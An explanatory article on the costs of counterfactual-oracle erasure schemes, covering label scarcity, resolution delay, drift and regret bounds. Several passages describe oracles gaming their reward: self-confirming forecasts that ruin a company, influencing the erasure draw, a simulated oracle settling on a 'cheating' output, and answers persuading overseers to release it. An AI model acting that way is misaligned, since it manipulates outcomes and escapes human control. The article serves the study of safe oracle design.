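# The costs of rewarding an AI's predictions only when they are randomly erased

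## What is an erasure scheme, and what does it cost?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A counterfactual oracle gets a reward for accuracy only in rare, randomly chosen cases in which nobody reads its answer. In those cases, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer against it. In all other cases, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this scheme in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) and called hiding an answer an "erasure". The scheme removes the reward for influencing events through answers. But the oracle's scores are few and late, and the people who asked sometimes receive no answer.

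### How accuracy can reward influence

Suppose banks and suppliers trust an AI forecaster, and someone asks it how likely a company is to fail within 90 days. Without a published forecast, the chance would be 30% (the figures here are invented). If the forecaster publishes 30%, the chance stays about the same. If it publishes 95%, lenders call in their loans, customers leave, and the chance rises to 95%. Both forecasts are accurate once people have read them, but they score differently under a common rule that deducts the square of the error. The expected deduction for an accurate probability p is p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the expected score is −0.21 for the 30% forecast and about −0.05 for the 95% forecast. Training the forecaster towards higher scores therefore favours the forecast that ruins the company. A forecast that helps bring about the outcome it states is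 called a self-confirming prediction. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a forum discussion of the design, gives a more extreme example, in which a predicted share price of zero drives away investors and customers and so bankrupts the firm.

It is hard to establish how much forecasts influence outcomes in practice. Auditors publicly warn when they doubt that a company will survive, and those companies often do go bankrupt, but that would also happen if auditors were merely good forecasters. *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy* (2021) addresses this problem with a sensitivity analysis, which examines how much an estimated effect depends on assumptions about factors missing from the data. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants adapted their behaviour to an AI's repeated predictions. The accuracy of the predictions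 rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the policy that generated them stayed fixed. Neither study shows a forecaster exploiting its influence, since auditors earn no bonus for bankruptcies and the AI in the experiment was not learning. A system that did learn from its accuracy would have been rewarded for that 8.5-point increase.

Rewarding accuracy also doesn't determine which of several self-confirming predictions a system will make. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, considered a highly trusted oracle for the stock market. People would buy if it forecast rising prices and sell if it forecast falling ones, so either forecast would come true. They worried that an oracle rewarded for accuracy would favour whichever future is easiest to predict, which need not be a good one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*,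 see a similar pressure in current methods that reward a model's outputs for their effect on human evaluators. They propose training on a fixed dataset, so that nothing that happens after deployment affects training. An erasure scheme keeps the feedback but prevents the predictions it rewards from affecting the outcome.

### The design step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke started from a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. If its operators always switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer, such an answer would gain it nothing, but neither would a correct one, and the oracle would be useless. Their design brings back the reward for correct answers in a small share of episodes. An episode consists of one question, one answer and, after an erasure,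 the later scoring of that answer. It runs as follows:

1. People ask about F, a quantity that someone can measure later, for instance a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, a number o.
3. A random draw determines whether the erasure event E occurs. The chance that it does is the erasure probability, ε.
4. If E does not occur, the oracle shuts down immediately with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do people see o, which is now a read answer.
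5. If E occurs, nobody ever sees o. An automatic system records it, follows F through a source that the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close o came. The episode then ends.

The whole scheme fits into one formula:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E equals 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what it believes. For a numerical question, that means reporting the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g yields such a rule, g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Choosing g(o) = o² gives the quadratic score −(F − o)² plus F², a term that the answer cannot affect in an erasure.

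The answer that earns the most under this reward is E(F|E), the expected value of F given that an erasure has occurred. (E before a bracket stands for an expected value, E alone for the erasure.) Read answers contribute zero whatever they contain, so only the erased ones matter. For those, the expected quadratic score splits into two parts:

E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F|E) − (o − E(F|E))²

The variance, Var(F|E), measures how uncertain F remains when nobody has seen the answer. The choice of o therefore affects neither that variance nor E(F|E), only the last term, which is zero exactly when o = E(F|E). In the example of the company, the chance of failure after an erasure stays at 30%. An answer of 0.95 would then have an expected score of about −0.63, against −0.21 for an answer of 0.30, so announcing a failure no longer improves the score.

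An answer that is read receives a reward of zero, which is the highest value the quadratic score can take, so its reward is at least as high as that of the best erased answer. This does no harm as long as the draw is truly random, but an oracle that could influence the draw could raise its reward by preventing erasures. The designers must therefore make sure that the oracle cannot affect the random device.

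Averaged over all episodes, the expected reward for an answer is ε times its expected score in an erasure. Multiplying by a positive constant does not change which answer is best, so an oracle that already had all the relevant knowledge would do best with the same answer whether ε was one in two or one in a million. A small ε is a drawback for a system that must learn from its scores, because it receives fewer of them.

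*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises a more basic objection to E(F|E). The premise "nobody reads this answer" is false as soon as somebody reads it, so the answer describes the wrong world wherever the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe. Armstrong had granted much the same in *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the question. Next month's rainfall is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. The company's 30% is a fair guide for a lender who keeps it private, but a poor one for a newspaper that prints it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own simulation reproduces this gap, and no choice of ε closes it. The objection limits which questions suit the design, whereas the costs of running the design arise even for questions that suit it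 perfectly.

### Erasure as the choice of a training example

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described something very close to this scheme in ordinary machine learning terms. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the usual workflow, in which developers collect and label training data, train a system, and deploy it. The data then lose relevance as the world changes, and they may contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. Ideally, the training data would be a random sample of the cases the system meets after deployment, and training would never stop. Christiano's "counterfactual oversight" does this by letting the system decide each case first, and then using a random draw to determine whether the case is labeled and used for training. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot behave well in the training cases and differently in the rest.

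*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, which Wei Dai posted in September 2019, explains that "erasure" just means the current episode has become a training episode. For a forecast, the label is the observed outcome, which the automatic system uses to score the erased answer. Dai stressed that the answer must not causally influence the label. A commenter in *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* stated this as "just don't let model output causally influence training labels". The scheme also doesn't depend on rewards in the narrow sense. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) answered a query from Christiano by concluding that a plain sequence predictor, with no reward function, can keep the design counterfactual.

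It matters that the draw comes after the answer. Historical records also contain outcomes the oracle did not influence, and they are far easier to obtain. But Rubi and Johannes pointed out that hiding predictions at random during deployment trains the system on predictions that would normally have affected the world, and that this can produce a different system from one trained only on old data.

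Dai did not believe that the scheme makes an oracle safe in general, because training might produce a system that pursues something other than its score in the current episode, or a hostile party might gain control of the scoring. He thought the claim in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that its designs are "both safe and useful" was wrong or misleading. Armstrong and O'Rourke do state their assumptions that the oracle maximises reward only within the episode and that the automatic scorer resists manipulation. If those assumptions fail, the scheme loses much of its benefit but keeps its costs, which Christiano and Dai saw as largely the familiar costs of obtaining labels. Christiano expected the full procedure to be overkill in most cases, and a cheaper alternative to be available wherever it proved expensive.

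### Four costs and a running example

Rubi and Johannes called this way of training expensive and time-consuming, and added that it misses chances to learn useful information. These are separate problems that call for different remedies.

Only a fraction ε of answers ever receives a label, and those labels arrive late. The oracle learns nothing from an erased answer until the outcome becomes clear, and the time from the question to that point is the resolution delay, τ. Any forecaster that learns from real outcomes has to wait as long, but under an erasure scheme the oracle also has few labels to learn from.

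An erasure also leaves the person who wanted to know F without an answer, and that person is not allowed to ask a second oracle the same question.

Finally, someone has to measure the outcome. A share price takes almost no effort to look up, but some questions have no outcome unless people create one. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that asking whether a medical treatment will work yields useful information only if someone actually tests the treatment after an erasure. In *Contest*, Armstrong considered which of a million research projects to fund. The counterfactual oracle can help there only if the funder commits to choosing two teams at random after an erasure, paying both for a year, and comparing the results, which yields a single label.

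Suppose people ask an oracle 100 questions a day, each answer is erased independently with probability ε = 1%, and each outcome becomes known exactly τ = 90 days after the question. On average, one answer a day is erased and people read the other 99. The oracle receives no labels before day 90. After a year it has answered 36,500 questions, and about 365 of the answers were erased. The outcomes for the last 90 days of erasures are not yet known, so the oracle has received about 275 labels. In general, with N questions a day, the expected number of labels after t days is εN(t − τ) for t > τ. An oracle that learned from every answer would have the same 90-day delay but would have received 27,500 labels after a year.

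These figures are averages. The service would have no erasures on roughly 37% of days, and the yearly total would average 365, with a standard deviation of about 19. If the questions needed specially arranged trials, the service would also have to pay for about 365 trials a year.

The 1% is an assumption, since Armstrong and O'Rourke call the probability of erasure small but give no figure. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* suggests "say 0.001%" per decision for a related scheme in which a system occasionally consults a human overseer. He had in mind systems that make very many decisions and can predict the overseer from other information. At that rate, the service with 100 questions a day would wait 1,000 days, on average, for its first erasure, and another 90 days for its first label.

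## How well can a system learn when only erased answers are scored?

After T questions, an oracle has received about εT labels, leaving aside those still outstanding because nobody knows the outcome yet. The simplest way to learn from them is to average. Suppose that every question asks for the same kind of quantity, and that after an erasure the outcomes are independent, with mean μ and variance σ². (These are E(F|E) and Var(F|E) again.) An oracle that knew μ would still have an expected squared error of σ², because the outcomes vary. An oracle that answers with the average of m labels has an expected squared error of σ² + σ²/m, since the average itself varies around μ with variance σ²/m. Putting εT for m gives the cost of having few labels:

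excess squared error ≈ σ²/(εT)

For σ² = 1 and T = 1,000, the formula gives these values:

| Erasure probability | Labels | Excess error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1 | about 2 |

Losing nine tenths of its labels therefore increases the oracle's total error by less than 1%, because nearly all of that error comes from randomness in the outcomes. At an erasure rate of 0.1%, the error roughly doubles. That last row is only a rough guide, since 1,000 questions produce no erasures about 37% of the time, leaving the oracle with only its starting guess.

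These figures favour the oracle, because real questions do not all ask for the same number. If the questions fall into d unrelated groups of equal size, each group gets only m/d labels and the excess error becomes dσ²/m. At ε = 1%, the service with 100 questions a day has about 275 labels after a year. With 26 groups, each group has between 10 and 11 labels on average, and the excess error is about 0.09σ², compared with 0.0009σ² if every answer received a label. With 1,000 groups, about three quarters would have no labels. A system needs fewer labels if it can apply what it learns from one group to another, or if it knows a lot before its first erasure.

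### Armstrong's two simulations

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a task with 26 fictional companies. The oracle is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes one company as input and predicts that company's profit. If nobody reads the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people read it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, and people read the prediction, the company earns 7.8.

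The network learns only from erased answers, and its squared error on them falls to zero. Its error on read answers does not, because it still predicts what each company would earn if nobody read the prediction. If that amount is u, the trained network predicts u, the company earns 1.3u when the prediction is read, and the squared error is 0.09u². If all 26 companies come up equally often, the squared error on read answers should settle at an average of about 19, a typical miss of more than 4 units of profit.

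The horizontal axis of Armstrong and O'Rourke's chart counts only erased episodes, with a mark every 500, so the oracle can seem to learn faster than it does. The paper does not state an erasure probability ε. If ε were 1%, 500 erased episodes would take 50,000 questions, or 500 days for the service with 100 questions a day. At 0.1%, they would take 500,000 questions and almost 14 years.

The task is also about as easy as forecasting can be. Each company's profit is fixed when nobody reads the oracle's answer, so an oracle could memorise the profits from one label per company. If each question concerns a company picked at random, it takes about 100 erasures on average for all 26 to come up, or about 10,000 questions at ε = 1%. The simulation shows that a network can learn from erasures alone, but it gives little idea of how many erasures a harder task would require.

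Armstrong's second simulation has random outcomes and a stated erasure probability of one in ten. At each step, the oracle outputs a number between −5 and 5. The mean and spread of the outcome depend on the number the world receives, and the oracle's loss is the squared difference between its number and the outcome. In an erasure, the world receives a 0 instead of the oracle's number, so the outcome has mean 1 and variance 1 whatever the oracle's output. The oracle's learning rule is to output the average of all the outcomes it has seen in erasures.

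Its estimate quickly approached 1, although it learned from only one outcome in ten. This is consistent with the formula above, which gives an excess error of only 0.01 after 1,000 steps at ε = 10%. Armstrong describes the loss as converging to zero, but his expression leaves out the outcome's variance, which no prediction can remove. With the variance included, the loss converges to 1.

For comparison, Armstrong gave the same averaging rule to an oracle that trained on every answer, with none erased, and ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each. In 69.3% of the runs it settled at an output of 4, with a loss of 16. In the other 30.7% it got stuck at −5, with a loss of 9. Its loss had been lower in the early steps, while it was still "learning". Both results follow from Armstrong's equations. When the oracle outputs 4, the outcomes average 4, so its running average stays there, but their standard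 deviation is 4, which gives a variance of 16. When it outputs −5, the outcome is −8. The oracle would follow the outcome downwards, but its output cannot go below −5, so it stays 3 units off.

This oracle had ten times as many labels and did far worse, because its own outputs had shaped those labels. The counterfactual oracle also makes errors on answers that people read. It outputs 1, and when the world receives a 1, outcomes average 2 with a variance of 1. The expected squared error for its readers is therefore 2, still much lower than 9 or 16.

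However, the gap is partly due to the example. Armstrong chose a convoluted relation between predictions and outcomes so that it would display many kinds of behaviour, and the losing oracle ignored its own influence. Another oracle in the same model first tried the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5, then stayed with the one that had the lowest average loss. Its loss on read answers was about 1, lower than the counterfactual oracle's 2. But when Armstrong let it choose among 101 numbers, it found the one he had included to represent cheating, such as hacking the set-up or tricking a human, and output only that number from then on.

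### Why a label teaches more than a reward

Both simulations train the oracle on the erased outcome itself. The reward formula R = I_E · S(F, o) would also allow less informative feedback, in which the oracle receives only the number R. Suppose the oracle gives a company a 30% chance of failing, an erasure occurs, and the company survives. The outcome is then 0, which is enough to score every answer the oracle might have given. Under the quadratic rule, 10% would have scored −0.01, 30% scores −0.09, and 90% would have scored −0.81. The outcome also shows in which direction the answer should have moved, whereas a reward of −0.09 on its own shows only how the 30% answer scored.

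An oracle given the scoring rule and the two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, could calculate the label from a score of −0.09. But a reinforcement learner, which adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to get more reward, normally treats the reward only as a number and doesn't use it to infer the label. It has to try another answer to find out whether it is better, and under an erasure scheme most of its answers receive no score.

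Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) distinguish two problems in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a textbook on forecasting with almost no assumptions about how outcomes arise. In the first, the forecaster sees the outcome and can calculate the loss of every available option. In the second, called the "multi-armed bandit" problem, the forecaster sees only the loss of the option it chose. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) considers forecasters who face the second problem and also have few labels, where each label is "a single loss vector entry", meaning the loss of one option in one round.

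The difference is large when there are many possible answers. Suppose the oracle may answer with any whole percentage from 0 to 100. Each label can be used to score all 101 answers, so the 275 labels the service collects in its first year would give every answer 275 scores. If the oracle received 275 rewards instead and spread its tries evenly, each answer would have fewer than three scores on average.

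An erasure scheme does not need to use the poorer feedback, because the automatic scorer must have the outcome anyway. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai lists supervised training (training on labels) as the design's first essential characteristic. His reason was safety, since he considered supervised training less open to manipulation than reinforcement learning, but it also makes much better use of each erasure.

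### The dispute over zero rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives every read answer a reward of zero, which creates a further problem for an oracle that learns from rewards. In a forum discussion of the design, Michaël Trazzi argued that a small enough ε would make learning extremely slow. He also thought the oracle's history would fill with questions and predictions paired with zeros, which could mislead it so badly that it never learned anything. Wei Dai asked why read answers should receive a reward at all, when the training procedure could skip the update after them. Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. He reported that Armstrong, in conversation, had seemed to regard a zero as equivalent to skipping the update, or at worst as something that slows learning, but Trazzi disagreed with that view.

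Whether Armstrong's equivalence holds depends on the learning method. The basic policy-gradient method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, changes the system in proportion to the reward it has just received, so a reward of zero changes nothing and the equivalence holds exactly. Other methods estimate the average reward for each answer. They count a zero as an observation like any other, and under the quadratic score zero is the best possible reward.

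An oracle can end up preferring a bad answer because that answer happened never to be scored. Suppose a recurring question has two possible answers, a good one that scores −0.1 in every erasure and a bad one that scores −0.9, and that the reward is zero when there is no erasure. The oracle tries each answer 100 times at ε = 1%, then picks the one with the higher average reward. The chance that the bad answer is never erased is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that the good answer is erased at least once is about 63%. Both happen in about 23% of runs. The bad answer then averages exactly zero and the good one averages less than zero, so the oracle picks the bad one.

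The same calculation for other kinds of feedback gives the following shares of runs, rounded to whole percentages:

| Feedback | Prefers the good answer | Cannot tell | Prefers the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, with zeros for read answers | 63% | 13% | 23% |
| Rewards, with read answers skipped | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Labels, with read answers skipped | 87% | 13% | 0% |

Skipping does not by itself produce more correct choices here. If the oracle tossed a coin whenever it could not tell, it would choose correctly in about 70% of runs, with or without the zeros. But skipping stops an answer without a score from looking like a perfect one, so the oracle can recognise that it needs more tries. Labels help much more, because a single erasure of either answer reveals the scores of both, and the chance of no erasure in 200 tries is only 13%.

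In this example the zeros delay learning but do not prevent it, which is close to the view that Trazzi attributed to Armstrong. With 500 tries of each answer instead of 100, the oracle prefers the bad answer in fewer than 1% of runs. But the delay grows with the number of possible answers. With 101 possible percentages, any answer that has never been erased has an average of zero, which is higher than the average of nearly every answer that has. An oracle that always picks the highest average therefore repeats one answer until that answer is scored, then moves to the next, and at ε = 1% it needs about 10,100 questions to score them all. Dai's remedy has no drawbacks, so there is little reason to accept this delay.

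Skipping does not address another of Trazzi's worries. An oracle that has learned nothing yet gives roughly random answers, people read nearly all of them, and one might be a message that persuades its readers to release the system. If a random answer has a chance q of being such a message, people will read about q/ε such messages before the first erasure. This is why Trazzi considered the scheme unsafe when ε is as small as q. Another participant thought the chance of producing such a message at random was infinitesimal. That seems right for messages of any length. If so, any ε large enough for learning is also far larger than q.

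### Label-efficient prediction

The calculations so far assume independent outcomes or fixed scores, but learning theory offers a guarantee that requires neither assumption. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a forecaster who makes a guess and then sees the true value only if he asks for it, which he cannot do often. Helmbold and Panizza had proposed the problem earlier. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook gives the method and the proofs.

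The forecaster has K "experts" to choose from, which can be any prediction rules, for instance ten different forecasting models. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of whichever expert turns out to have been the best. The method works as follows:

1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the forecaster picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and uses its prediction.
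3. A biased coin gives the forecaster the label with probability ε.
4. If the label arrives, the forecaster multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−ηℓ/ε), where ℓ is that expert's loss and η is a learning rate. If not, it leaves all the weights alone.

Dai proposed leaving the weights unchanged when an answer is read. Dividing by ε makes up for the missing labels, because an expert with a loss of ℓ is assigned ℓ/ε with probability ε and zero otherwise, which averages to ℓ. The method records zeros for unlabelled questions, but it avoids the trap in the two-answer example because each zero applies to all the experts at once, so none can gain by going unscored.

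The price is that the charges become larger and more erratic as ε shrinks. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the expected regret after T questions is at most

Tη/(2ε) + (ln K)/η

A high learning rate increases the first term, because the forecaster reacts too strongly to a few large charges. A low one increases the second, because the forecaster takes too long to drop bad experts. The best compromise is η = √(2ε ln K / T), and since the expected number of labels is m = εT, the bound becomes

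expected regret ≤ T√(2 ln K / m) = √(2T ln K / ε)

For a fixed number of questions, the bound therefore grows as 1/√ε, so cutting the erasure probability ε by a factor of 100 multiplies the bound by 10.

Suppose the service chooses among ten forecasting models. If all of the roughly 365 labels from a year of erasures arrived immediately, the bound would be about 0.11 per question. With a label for every answer, it would be 0.011. The number of models matters much less, because the bound depends on it only through its logarithm. Choosing among 1,000 models instead of ten would require only three times as many labels for the same bound.

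These bounds are on the expected regret, so the regret in a single run may be higher. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove a bound that holds with any chosen probability, but it is much weaker. For ten models, 365 labels and a probability of 95%, it is about 0.97 per question, which guarantees almost nothing because the loss can never exceed 1.

No method can improve how worst-case regret depends on m, the number of labels. To prove this for two experts, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use outcomes that behave like a slightly biased coin. One side comes up with probability 1/2 + 1/(4√m), which is about 51.3% for 365 labels, and the forecaster does not know which side it is. Even after seeing m tosses, any forecaster will favour the wrong side with a probability of at least 28%. Its expected regret is therefore at least 0.14T/√m over T questions, or about 0.007 per question for 365 labels. The upper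 bound for two experts is much higher, at about 0.06 per question, but both bounds shrink as 1/√m. With K experts, the best achievable regret per question is of order √(ln K / m), which depends on the number of labels and not on the number of questions. The regret per question can fall to zero even as the share of labelled questions does, as long as the number of labels grows faster than log T · log log T.

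The averaging oracle seemed to follow a harsher rule because its excess error grows as 1/ε, but the two rules measure different things. With m labels, an average typically misses the true mean by about σ/√m. The quadratic score squares that miss, giving σ²/m, whereas in the worst case for experts the loss grows in direct proportion to the size of the mistake. Excess squared error therefore rises faster as labels become scarcer, but with more than a handful of labels it is much smaller to begin with. Learning from experts also works better on easier problems. If one expert never makes a mistake, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound improves to the order of T ln(KT)/m, which falls as 1/m. The 26 companies are an easy problem of this kind because their unread profits are perfectly predictable.

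Later research has improved on the standard rate of T/√m, but an erasure scheme can make only limited use of it. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) lets the forecaster ask for the best option before it chooses. The improvement begins only when the number of queries reaches the order of T^(2/3), roughly 1,100 for 36,500 questions, and nobody can tell the forecaster in advance whether a company will fail in the next 90 days.

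In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), Castro, Hellström and van Erven leave the outcomes unchanged but choose more carefully which ones to look at. In a simulation with 50,000 predictions and 225 experts, their forecaster had only slightly more regret than one that used every label, although it collected far fewer. The method saves the most labels when one expert is clearly better than the rest, but in the worst case it still collects a large share of them. An erasure scheme would have to adopt this method with care, because if the oracle's predictions help determine when an erasure occurs, the oracle has some control over a draw it must not be able to influence.

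The guarantee for label-efficient prediction also requires that the outcome not depend on the forecaster's current guess, though it may depend on earlier ones. Erased answers meet this condition because nobody reads them, but read answers meet it only when reading them doesn't affect the outcome, as with next month's rainfall. If the oracle predicts the share price of a company whose investors follow it, the guarantee covers only how well it predicts what the price would have been without readers. The readers may see larger errors, as they do in both of Armstrong's simulations.

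For questions that meet the condition, the bound can also be used to estimate how long learning might take. Guaranteeing an expected regret of at most 0.05 per question, with ten models to choose from, requires about 1,840 labels. If every answer received a label, the service would ask enough questions in 18 days. At ε = 1%, it would need about five years, and the last label would arrive 90 days after that.

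## What does waiting for outcomes cost?

To collect n labels, an oracle must answer n/ε questions on average. At N questions a day, that takes n/(Nε) days, and the last outcome becomes known τ days later:

time to n labels ≈ n/(Nε) + τ

For the service with 100 questions a day and a 90-day delay, collecting 1,000 labels takes this long:

| Erasure probability | Days of asking | Days of waiting | Total | Share spent waiting |
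|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 190 | 47% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 10,090 | 1% |

Any system that learns from real outcomes has to wait the 90 days. Erasure only adds to the time spent asking questions, which at ε = 1% is 990 days longer than if every answer received a label. Raising ε from 1% to 10% saves 900 days, but raising it from 10% to 100% saves only another 90. Asking more questions per day also shortens this time. A service with 10,000 questions a day would have its 1,000 labels after 100 days even at ε = 1%, including the 90 days spent waiting for outcomes.

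Erasure makes the wait more demanding, though, because the service has to hide each erased answer until the outcome is known and prevent anyone from asking the question again in the meantime. An ordinary forecaster can publish an answer and score it later. On average, Nετ answers are hidden at any time, which is 90 in the running example and 900 at ε = 10%. If the questions were about events five years ahead, the service would have to hide about 1,800 answers even at ε = 1%.

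### When delay adds to the loss and when it multiplies it

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of a delay on regret depends on how the outcomes arise. If the outcomes are independent and their distribution never changes, a delay adds a fixed amount to the total regret. When labels show the full outcome, this is because a delayed learner knows on any given day what an undelayed learner knew τ days earlier. Its extra regret therefore comes only from the questions it answers before its first label arrives.

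In the running example, those are the first 9,000 questions. If the oracle's starting guesses score 0.1 worse per question than the best available forecasts, the delay worsens the total score by at most 900. That averages 0.025 per question over the first year and 0.0025 over ten years. The erasure probability doesn't affect this amount, because no labels arrive in the first 90 days at any ε.

The result also requires that the delay not depend on the outcome, and a careless scorer can easily break this condition. Suppose the question is whether a company will fail within 90 days. A failure can be scored on the day it happens, but survival can't be confirmed until day 90. The first labels to arrive would therefore all be failures, and an oracle that trained on them immediately would learn to predict failure far too often. The scorer can prevent this by holding every label until day 90, but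 this delays learning.

The cost is much higher if the oracle needs a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, like the one for label-efficient prediction. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, showed that the best worst-case strategy is to divide up the sequence. If each label arrives D questions late, the forecaster runs D + 1 separate copies of an ordinary method and lets them take turns. By the time a copy's next turn comes, its last label has arrived, so no copy ever experiences a delay. But each copy learns from only one label in D + 1. If the ordinary method has a regret of at most f(T) after T questions, the copies together have a regret of at most

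(D + 1) · f(T/(D + 1))

When f(T) grows as √T, as it usually does, this is √(D + 1) times the regret without a delay. The forecaster cannot avoid this increase, because the outcomes might change only once every D + 1 questions. The first label from one stretch of D + 1 questions would then arrive after the next stretch had already begun.

A delay of 90 days at 100 questions a day makes D = 9,000, which increases the regret bound by a factor of about 95. With ten forecasting models and a label for every answer, the delay raises the one-year bound from 0.011 per question to about 1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

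Erasure barely makes this worse. Joulani and colleagues extended the method to delays of varying length by creating a new copy only when all the existing ones are waiting for labels. The multiplier then depends on the largest number of labels outstanding at once. At ε = 1% that number is typically around 100 instead of 9,000, because a read answer has no label to wait for. The multiplier is therefore about 10, which again raises the bound to about 1, this time from 0.11 for 365 labels. A year contains only four 90-day stretches, and if the outcomes change only between stretches, one label from a stretch is as useful as 9,000.

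Delays of varying length are not a serious problem if their average is finite, because the number of outstanding labels then stays close to the average number of questions asked during a delay. But some questions might never resolve, and the theoretical results are much weaker when delays have no limit. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) shows only that the forecasts converge eventually in this case. A service can avoid the problem by asking only questions with a deadline.

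### Drift and replaced models

Most real forecasting lies between an unchanging world and the worst case. The world changes gradually, so old labels become less informative about new questions, which is what drift means. A simple model shows how drift interacts with ε. Suppose that the mean μ of the outcomes moves by a small random step each day, with variance v, and that each outcome depends on μ as it was on the day of the question. The oracle averages the outcomes of erased questions from a window of w days, the most recent ones it has. Its excess squared error is then about

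vτ + vw/3 + σ²/(Nεw)

Here vτ is the drift since the newest label's question was asked, and vw/3 is the additional drift within the window. The last term is the error from having few labels. A longer window provides more labels but includes older ones, and the best length is w = √(3σ²/(Nεv)). The table uses σ² = 1 and v = 0.001, so μ typically moves by 0.3 in 90 days.

| Erasure probability | Best window | Error from waiting | Remaining excess error | Total excess error |
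|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 days | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.094 |
| 10% | 17 days | 0.09 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| 1% | 55 days | 0.09 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
| 0.1% | 173 days | 0.09 | 0.115 | 0.205 |

Without drift, cutting ε from 100% to 1% made the excess error a hundred times larger. Here, with drift, the same cut increases it by only about a third, because most of the error comes from the wait, which both oracles share. But an oracle with few labels no longer catches up eventually, as it would in an unchanging world, because its old labels become less useful while it collects new ones.

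The oracle may also change. Developers release new models so often that an oracle may be out of date before its first labels arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of AI capabilities, and in July 2026 it reported how long each model had led the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The 17 models that followed it by June 2026 led for a median of about seven weeks. Of those whose lead had ended, only o1 and o1-mini had led for more than 90 days.

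In seven weeks, the service would erase 49 of a model's answers and receive no labels for them. A model that learned from every answer would have no labels either, so erasure doesn't cause the lack of labels. Erasure matters more for questions that resolve within a week. A model would then receive about 42 labels during its seven weeks at the top, compared with 4,200 if every answer received one.

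These figures somewhat overstate the turnover. Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and a model that loses the lead can stay in use for years. A model's labels also remain useful after it is replaced, because the outcome of an erased question can also be used to score a successor's answer if the successor had no access to the outcome when it answered.

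### Asking shorter questions

The service can shorten the wait by asking about tomorrow instead of next quarter. If the world does not change, this helps little when the erasure probability is low. With a delay of one day, the service collects 1,000 labels in 1,001 days instead of 1,090 at ε = 1%, and in 101 days instead of 190 at ε = 10%. Under drift, the gain is much larger. In the model above, the error from waiting falls from 0.09 to 0.001, which reduces the total error at ε = 1% from 0.127 to about 0.038.

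*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains language models on next-day questions. Every evening the system uses 72 websites to generate questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range, and keeps about 500. A language model searches the web and gives a probability for each. The system stores the model's searches, reasoning and forecast, looks up the outcomes the following evening, and only then calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training, so learning from delayed outcomes is practical when the delay is one day.

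Over five days, Han and colleagues found that 35.65% of questions had no retrievable outcome on the evening after they were asked. Their system discards these questions, although some of the outcomes would have appeared a few days later. They acknowledge that this wastes useful labels and leave longer delays to future work. The loss would be a bigger problem for an erasure scheme. At the same rate of loss, asking 500 questions a day provides about 2,600 labels in eight days, while a scheme with ε = 1% would need 800 days to collect as many.

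It is unclear how much skill at next-day questions helps with distant ones. Han and colleagues found that models trained on yes-or-no questions also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones, but all these questions resolved within a day or so. The abstract of *h1* (2025) reports that training on chains of short maths problems improved accuracy on harder competition problems by a factor of up to 2.06. This is only an analogy, because the "horizon" in that work is the number of reasoning steps. A model can't check a forecast of next year's interest rates by reasoning carefully today, as it can check each step of a long proof.

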